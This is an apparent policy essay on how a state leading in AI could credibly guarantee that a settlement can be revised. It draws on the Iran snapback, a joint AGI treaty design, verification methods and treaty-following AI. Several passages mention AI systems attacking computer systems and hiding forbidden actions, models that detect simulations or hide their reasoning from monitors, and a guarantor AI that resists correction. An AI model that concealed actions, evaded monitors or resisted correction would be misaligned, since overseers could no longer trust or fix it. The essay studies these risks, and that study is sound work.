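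Permanent members of the UN Security Council can normally veto new sanctions. Under the "snapback" provision of the Iran nuclear deal, if a participant notified the Council of serious violations, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member that wanted the sanctions back could veto that resolution, and members friendly to Iran could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning. JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) describes this as a deliberate way around the veto.

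The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to reduce its compliance about a year later, according to Opinio Juris' *UN Sanctions on Iran* (2026). Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On 28 August, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted then failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*. The sanctions returned on 27 September. The Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return* reports that they included bans on uranium enrichment and missile development as well as economic measures, and that Iran moved to suspend its agreement with the nuclear inspectors.

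The legal mechanism had worked, but enforcement still required new decisions that Russia and China could block. The Secretary-General proposed experts to monitor the sanctions, but the Council never approved them. Russia and China opposed reviving the sanctions committee even after the nuclear agency's board referred Iran to the Council, as Massoud reported in *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the experts' mandate, although 11 of the 15 members supported it.

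Russia argued that the resolution behind the deal had expired on 18 October 2025, leaving no legal basis for the panel. France replied that the snapback had restored the older sanctions before that date, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Iran also rejected the snapback. Iran International's *E3 says Iran left no choice but to reimpose UN sanctions* quotes Iran's foreign minister recalling that UN officials declined to restore the sanctions in 2020, when the Council was also divided.

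By September 2026 the sanctions were still in force, but a war in Iran had lasted more than six months and reached a stalemate. Since the 2025 strikes, inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). Because the strikes came before the snapback, it is hard to say how much effect the sanctions had.

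A reversibility guarantee could improve on this design by making enforcement automatic too. The parties could appoint and fund the monitors, and agree on how to replace them, before they are needed. The penalty should also last as long as the promise. The three European governments used the snapback about seven weeks before it was due to expire, and an enforcer that will soon lose a penalty has a reason to use it even if talks might still succeed. Smaller penalties that grow with each month of delay and stop when the leader complies would leave the leader something to gain by returning to the agreement.

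The Iranian case is less encouraging because the snapback threatened the weaker party. No comparable automatic penalty applied to the United States when it withdrew, and Iran responded mainly by no longer meeting some of its own commitments. A guarantee against an AI leader needs a penalty that works on the strongest party, possibly even after that party has gained the power to ignore the Council.

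The trigger might be easier to choose here than in the cases Patell and Guest consider, where a rival could forge evidence of an attack to make the leader's defences shut down. A rival could hardly forge the absence of a scheduled conference. Suppose the leader's exclusive licences lapse unless the conference opens by 1 March, and only the rival can grant an extension. Everyone would know on 2 March whether the leader had met the deadline. The leader could still open the conference on time and reject every proposal, so the parties would also need a tribunal to rule on bad faith, which would be slower and easier to dispute than checking a date.

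An emergency override would help if the mechanism went wrong. Patell and Guest note that a false alarm could become a disaster without one, but that a dominant state might abuse it. A brief suspension that the rival or an independent tribunal must confirm would be safer than leaving the decision to the leader. The leader could also build new AI systems outside the mechanism, which raises technical problems of control and inspection.

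### Reputation and domestic institutions

Governments often keep promises because breaking them would make other states less willing to trade, form alliances or believe the next promise. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by M. Takei, which found that the threat of such reputational damage can make assurances credible. Other states would also start with more trust in a leader with a long record of honouring agreements.

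Other states can punish an AI leader for a bad reputation only if it still needs them. A leader that makes its own chips, medicines and weapons may not care whether anyone will sign another treaty with it. Fearon gives the related example of two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings cannot keep them honest, because the one who trusts wrongly may not live to retaliate. A rival that loses the means to resist may likewise be unable to retaliate, even if its country survives.

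Breaking the promise would still do some damage to leaders' reputations. They may care how history remembers them, and they might prefer being admired by a prosperous world to governing a resentful one. Patell and Guest doubt this would be enough by itself. Voters may not punish the breach either, especially if it makes them richer at an adversary's expense.

Anthropic (2026) gives a small example of a company revising its own promise. In 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause AI development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level. It dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026, explaining that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. It now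 separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and publishes non-binding safety goals.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that an Anthropic executive said unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers considered the commitments broken. Anthropic accepted the damage to its reputation. Its reasons may well have been sincere, but a rival would lose just as much if an AI leader sincerely decided that a revision had become too dangerous. A guarantee should therefore state which changes in circumstances would excuse the leader from keeping it, and let someone else decide whether they have occurred.

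Domestic law could make a breach slower and more public. Patell and Guest suggest giving the US Congress more control over the use of force. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who uses force without authorisation must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally stop within 60 days. But the government argued in 2011 that its air strikes in Libya did not count as "hostilities". A 2014 bill to replace the law covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to an attack by AI systems, which could involve no soldiers and be over in an hour.

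Even a perfect war powers law would not protect a right of revision, because a president can obstruct a conference without using force. A better law would require Congress to hold a public vote before the government refused or postponed a scheduled revision. It should also cover secret interference, such as bribing delegates. Presidents can now limit notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders, and can keep the full intelligence committees uninformed for more than 180 days by certifying that extraordinary circumstances continue.

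Patell and Guest also propose increasing oversight of secret weapons programmes and appointing officials with a record of restraint. New oversight could alarm a rival by suggesting that powerful weapons were on the way, and officials who have shown restraint might not keep doing so once they have much more power. Legislators can repeal a law that protects foreigners, and they may want to if breaking the promise would benefit their constituents. They may also find it harder to stop a president who no longer needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials. These institutions are likely to work best in the first years, when a public dispute can still delay the government.

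### Reducing the shift in power

A penalty works only if somebody can impose it, and the leader may grow too strong for anyone to do so. Fearon describes another option, which is to transfer some of the sources of power. In the old European balance of power, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make compensating gains so that they would have less reason to attack it.

The leader can benefit from this too. In the earlier example, the rival fights if its chance of winning is going to fall from 50% to 20%, and a war now would be worth 40 to the leader. If the leader hands over enough computing power to keep the rival's later chance at 30%, the rival waits and the leader can expect a peace worth 56. But the transfer must be complete before the balance of power shifts, and it helps only if the leader cannot switch the computers off or take them back.

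## Sharing control of the AI systems and checking compliance

Penalties leave the leader in command of its own AI systems. The parties could instead share control of those systems, so that the leader cannot break its promise without help. The most concrete plan for this is MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint AGI project, which he wrote for Forethought and modelled on Intelsat. He designed it to stop any single country from controlling superintelligence, not as a reversibility guarantee, but a guarantee would need similar rules about who votes, who holds the keys and who can switch the systems off.

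### Votes, keys and switches

The project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Half of its data centres would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, and give each founder a part. Nobody could decrypt the weights unless six of the nine founders agreed.

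Votes would depend on investment. The United States would have 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. The project would reserve 10% for countries that keep its rules and sell the remaining 23% to other countries and to companies. A simple majority would decide ordinary matters, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, including changes to the AI's aims and to the treaty, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

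The table applies these rules to several groups. It assumes that countries buy the whole 23% and that the reserved 10% goes to non-founders.

| Group | Votes | Founders | Can change the AI's aims | Can block a change | Can decrypt the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| The other eight founders | 15% | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All non-founders | 33% | 0 | No | No | No |
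| Everyone except the United States | 48% | 8 | No | Yes | Yes |
| All nine founders | 67% | 9 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The United States alone could not make the AI loyal to Washington. It would need almost 15 more percentage points of the vote and the support of five more founders, and any four of the other founders could stop it. This is a strong protection against a seizure of power. But the other members could not change the AI's aims without the United States, because they hold only 48% of the vote, far short of the required two-thirds. Rules that make change difficult preserve the initial arrangement, which in this case would put the United States in the strongest position.

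The United States would therefore have a veto over every revision of the settlement. Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision, so it could block enforcement against itself. MacAskill leaves China out of the founders because he presumes the United States would refuse. Even if China bought the whole 23%, it would be about nine points short of the third needed to block a decision, and it would have no switch and no part of the weights. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to limit the pace of AI development if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. Beijing would probably see MacAskill's voting rules as such a deal.

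Small details could weaken even the protection against capture. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought at least 22 of the 23 percentage points on sale, and only voting shares counted, the United States would have two-thirds of the votes. Under MacAskill's proposal, it would still need the support of five other founders to change the AI's aims. However, the treaty text in his appendix omits the founders' separate vote, so the United States could then change those aims alone.

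Splitting the weights protects them only while they are in storage. Chips have to decrypt a model to run it, and half of the project's chips would be in the US. If the US government seized a data centre while the model was running, it might be able to copy the weights before the other founders used their switches. MacAskill would split the weights only if this proves technically feasible.

He does not specify how many founders would have to act together to shut down a data centre. If any one founder could, and each had a 2% chance per year of doing it by mistake or during a quarrel, the chance of at least one shutdown in a year would be about 17%. Requiring three to act together would prevent most accidents, but would also give a government more time to seize the project. A rival would want its own switch, which the leader might see as a weapon against its economy. The parties could limit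 the rival's switch to the systems that enforce the settlement, so that using it would not turn off hospitals and power grids.

The draft doesn't say what happens if talks on the definitive terms fail, and this veto makes that gap matter more. If the interim terms continued, the United States would keep its veto. If they lapsed, the project might still own its models, but half of the computing power would be in the United States and no treaty would oblige Washington to share it. A reversibility guarantee would need a default other than these two. For example, if the members hadn't agreed on definitive terms by the deadline, the American share of the votes could fall to 30%, which would end the veto.

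### Making some actions impossible

Even with different votes, a leader could leave the project or build weapons outside it. A foreclosure guarantee is meant to prevent this by making the feared action impossible or very difficult. For Patell and Guest, that action is the destruction of other states. A reversibility guarantee would also have to prevent quieter acts, such as seizing the systems that protect a vote. A rival that was certain the leader could not do these things would not need to trust the leader's intentions or work out whether a penalty was large enough.

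A leader could withhold dangerous capabilities from its AI systems, such as the ability to design decisive weapons or carry out devastating cyberattacks. These abilities may emerge as a by-product of general progress, so developers would have to remove them deliberately. Inventions with both civilian and military uses would be even harder to deal with. An AI system that designs better rockets for satellites, for example, could also help design better missiles. Limits broad enough to exclude all such work would also exclude a great deal of useful science.

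Hardware could enforce some limits. Devices attached to AI chips, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), would block forbidden work. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology could take several years to develop. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) discusses the simpler measure of limiting how fast chips can exchange data. Chips with slow connections can still run many AI models, but are much less useful for training a large one together.

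The leader could also build weapons that work only in defence. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed these "active shields" in 1987. An active shield would fire only if it detected an attack. The rival would have to be sure that the leader could not remove this restriction, was not secretly building ordinary weapons, and had an arsenal made up mostly of active shields. The sensors would also have to be impossible to fool. In negotiations, each side would have a reason to favour trigger conditions that it secretly knew how to fake.

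A geographical limit is easier to build and agree on than one that depends on who started the war. A missile that disables itself over the rival's territory only has to detect its location. Electronic locks on nuclear weapons are a partial precedent. They stop an individual from firing a weapon without authorisation, but they do not restrain the state that owns it. None of these limits on weapons would prevent a leader from blocking a revision peacefully.

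### Whether an AI system would keep to a treaty

Peaceful obstruction might be easier to prevent by shaping how the AI systems that would have to carry it out behave. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers set out how their AI systems should behave. They compare this to a proposal for "treaty-following AI", AI systems that comply with their country's treaties.

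The specification for the leader's AI systems could include the reversibility guarantee's revision procedure. The systems would then refuse orders to remove eligible voters from a register, hide a petition or cancel a conference. This could partly make up for the loss of soldiers and officials who might have refused such orders.

An order to bomb a capital clearly violates a treaty on sovereignty. It is harder to tell whether a new residency rule obstructs a vote, as the dispute over Abyei showed. If the AI system decided such questions itself, it would become the settlement's highest court. The treaty should instead name a tribunal and require the AI system to follow its rulings.

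A specification would have some value even if the leader could change it. A government could commit to a public process for making changes, let auditors check whether anyone had removed the treaty duties, and limit access to versions without them. To break its promise, the leader would then have to ignore its own rules or change them in public, and either would warn the rival.

It is much less certain whether AI systems would follow the specification under pressure. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape the character of the company's Claude models have often changed their behaviour only in narrow contexts. AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

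This is a serious problem for treaty-following AI, because the promise matters most when a government with overwhelming power orders the system to block a revision, and no AI system has faced that situation. Developers can simulate the order, but the system may recognise the simulation or behave differently when the power is real. Reading the system's written reasoning may not help much either. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so inspectors who rely on that reasoning could miss a plan to disobey.

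Other recent results are more encouraging. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that devised training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. Training can therefore carry over to new situations, at least when researchers can define a problem and measure it.

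The parties could try to make treaty-breaking that kind of problem. They could build a large public collection of attempted breaches, with each side keeping some tests secret, and train the leader's systems until they refused to take part in any of them. This would probably stop the obvious breaches, but it would give less assurance that the systems would refuse new ones.

In each attempt, Chen and colleagues' agents trained their target model for only about 30 minutes on a single chip. Making a model less faithful may take just as little computing. Patell and Guest cite research showing that anyone with access to a model's weights can remove its trained refusals at little expense. A specification is therefore much more useful if the leader, acting alone, cannot access the weights.

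### What inspectors would have to establish

A rival would need inspectors to establish that the leader's known AI systems comply with the agreement, that the leader has no secret systems, and that future systems will have the same limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how inspectors might approach the first two tasks.

For a known system, inspectors first have to confirm that the developer has told the truth about the model, data and code it used. Otherwise the developer could show them a harmless model and run a different one. The inspectors can then test whether the real system has the required properties. To rule out secret systems, they have to account for all the work done in known data centres and make sure that nobody has hidden a data centre or a large, scattered collection of chips.

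A leader that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. Suppose inspectors have a 95% chance of catching forbidden work in a known data centre but only a 30% chance of finding a secret one. The leader would build a secret one, so the rival should assume that inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it.

AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, which may not inherit the limits placed on them. If each generation has a 95% chance of inheriting the limits intact, the chance that they survive ten generations is about 60%. At 99%, it is about 90%. Inspectors could improve these odds by testing each new system before it gets any power and leaving its predecessor in charge if the new system fails.

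Patell and Guest consider a more automatic solution, in which every AI system would refuse to help build a successor that lacks the same guarantee. They expect this to be extremely difficult, because developers cannot yet reliably control the behaviour of one generation of systems, let alone many. A leader could also avoid the restriction by using people or an older, unrestricted system to build the successor.

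Inspectors may also miss small breaches. Baker and colleagues consider only uses of AI that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. That covers training a forbidden model, but a leader might need far less computing power to tamper with a voter register. Only devices that monitor the chips' network traffic and security features inside the chips might detect small uses of an advanced model. Inspectors could therefore confirm that the leader had trained only permitted models and still miss what it did with one of them.

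### What inspectors could check, and how soon

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to catch violations. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and ordinary intelligence work.

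The methods that rely on people need relatively little preparation. If each had an independent 40% chance of exposing a violation, at least one of them would succeed 78% of the time. With all six methods at 40%, the figure would be 95%. But a government that frightened its engineers into silence would weaken both the interviews and the whistleblower programme. The methods that rely on people may also become less effective as AI takes over research, because fewer people would know about a violation. The hardware methods avoid that problem, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around them until researchers make substantial progress.

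*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) assesses several kinds of agreement under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres.

| Agreement | Verifiable today | Verifiable after five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Pool resources for a shared goal | Yes | Yes |
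| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse |
| Detect and respond to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | To a very limited degree | To a limited degree |

These assessments are more favourable to a joint project like MacAskill's than to active shields, because states can already check how partners use pooled resources but may never let a rival examine their weapons closely. The rules that matter most for a reversibility guarantee are those on what the leader's data centres may do, which are harder to check than the use of pooled resources but easier to check than weapons. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could check such rules within a few years if governments made a serious effort.

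Engineers might design and install monitoring devices outside the AI chips in as little as several months. New features inside the chips would take several years, because manufacturers would have to produce enough new chips to make up a meaningful share of the world's supply. A rival might still not trust those chips, since nobody can examine the entire structure of an advanced chip without destroying it.

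Harack and colleagues prefer a design that would let inspectors test an AI system without seeing it. As the leader's data centre works, its hardware produces cryptographic commitments, which are short codes that don't reveal the data but would no longer match if the data were changed. The leader later brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Software there checks that the data match the codes, runs the inspectors' tests, and releases only the results. The tests stay secret too, because a developer that knew them could train its system to pass.

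Parts of this already work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected one another's code and ran it on private data without revealing the data to each other. The method relied on confidential computing, a security feature of some existing chips that protects data while the chips process it. Harack thinks companies and regulators could use the method widely now for commercial AI, but that it would be unwise to rely on it if the United States or China were determined to break it. A system that could protect state secrets is still estimated to be a few years away, as it was in 2025.

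David (in Somerville) (2026), who is not an expert, agrees in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the technical tools are not ready. According to the post, governments that agreed to pause AI training today would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. A general shutdown would not be a substitute for those tools under a reversibility guarantee, which is supposed to last while the leader keeps using its AI.

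The United States and China could develop the tools together. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, want the two countries to do research on verification that both can trust, but caution that some available methods are more mature than others. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on the history of nuclear inspections to propose an exchange between verification experts, and recommends starting the technical work even if a treaty seems unlikely.

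Panda also warns against planning for the worst case. Governments that accepted only perfect verification would reject inspections that could deter cheating by making it risky. This is good advice for most agreements, including a limit on how many chips each side may have, because a small violation would change little. It applies less well when a single hidden AI system might give the leader a decisive advantage. A rival would want the most certainty about secret systems, but these may be the hardest for inspectors to rule out.

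Inspections could also help the leader. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can concentrate information and power, especially if the equipment used for it can also switch chips off. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### A guarantor that nobody could remove

Suppose engineers solve all these problems and build an AI system that protects the right to reopen the settlement, that the leader cannot disable, and whose instructions every successor inherits. This system would be stronger than any government and might last indefinitely, so it would itself be a form of lock-in. Hanson's objection that the long reflection would need a world government applies here too.

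The guarantor would also resist correction. Patell and Guest note that many researchers consider the ability to change an AI system's goals essential for preventing accidents, and that a method for making AI respect sovereignty forever could also make it obey a malicious principle forever. An honest mistake could be just as permanent. A programming error might lead the guarantor to treat an ordinary election as an illegal attempt to end revision, and a guarantor built to resist all interference would also resist engineers' attempts to fix the error.

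The parties could limit the damage from a mistake by entrenching only the revision procedure. The guarantor would make sure that votes took place on time and that people could propose changes safely, but would have no say over taxes, borders or the division of resources. The procedure may need correcting too, for example if its definition of a voter leaves out new kinds of minds, so the leader and the rival should be able to amend it if both agree.

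The parties would still have to decide who could switch the guarantor off. If the leader could do it alone, the guarantee would be worth little. If both sides had to agree, whichever side benefited from a fault could block its repair. They could instead let either side suspend the guarantor for a few weeks, with the leader's special powers suspended for the same period. The leader would then gain less from a false alarm, though somebody other than the guarantor would have to make the leader give up those powers.

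Dividing the guarantor into several systems would make it easier to repair, because people could shut down a faulty one while the others kept working. For example, five countries could each run a protective system, and at least three systems would have to agree before they used force. If each had an independent 10% chance of going wrong or falling under someone's control, the chance of this happening to three or more would be about 0.9%. If all five were copies of the same model, one hidden flaw could affect them all, and the chance could be as high as 10%. The countries should therefore use systems from different developers.

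Dividing control of the AI systems would not help the rival if the leader's allies ran most of them. The five would also have to remain strong enough together to stop the leader, which could outgrow them as easily as it could outgrow any other opponent. If they kept up with the leader, the five would still hold enormous power together.

A balance of power would need no guarantor, because the leader and the rival would both stay strong enough that neither could impose a permanent settlement. Patell and Guest treat this as an alternative to restraint, since it would prevent a decisive strategic advantage, whereas restraint is a promise not to use one. They cite a proposal to use FlexHEGs to preserve the balance even if one country could otherwise pull far ahead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests keeping advanced AI available to many parties and spreading data centres and essential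 parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, though China would presumably want its own share.

A balance is easier to correct than a permanent guarantor, since each side can change its own AI systems when they go wrong. It also does not depend on an AI system obeying a treaty in an untested situation. But the leader would have to give up much of its lead, and a balance can disappear quickly. If two countries started level and one doubled its AI capacity every six months while the other took seven, the faster one would be 2.7 times ahead after five years. To prevent this, the leader would have to keep slowing down or sharing its technology, and inspectors would have to check that it did.

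Two well-armed rivals might also fight, or race for dominance. A balance of power protects only the countries that are part of it. The United States and China could agree to divide the resources of space between themselves and refuse to renegotiate with anyone else. India or Brazil would then have as little hope of changing the deal as they would under a single dominant power.

For the next few years, a balance of power looks like the most realistic of these options, because a permanent guarantor would require more reliable AI and better inspections than anyone now has. Meanwhile, the parties could test a divided guarantor on a small task, such as ensuring that space mining licences expire on schedule, with a human tribunal able to overrule it. If it worked well for several years, they could extend its authority. If the leader pulled far ahead before then, the rival would have little to rely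 on except the leader's promises.
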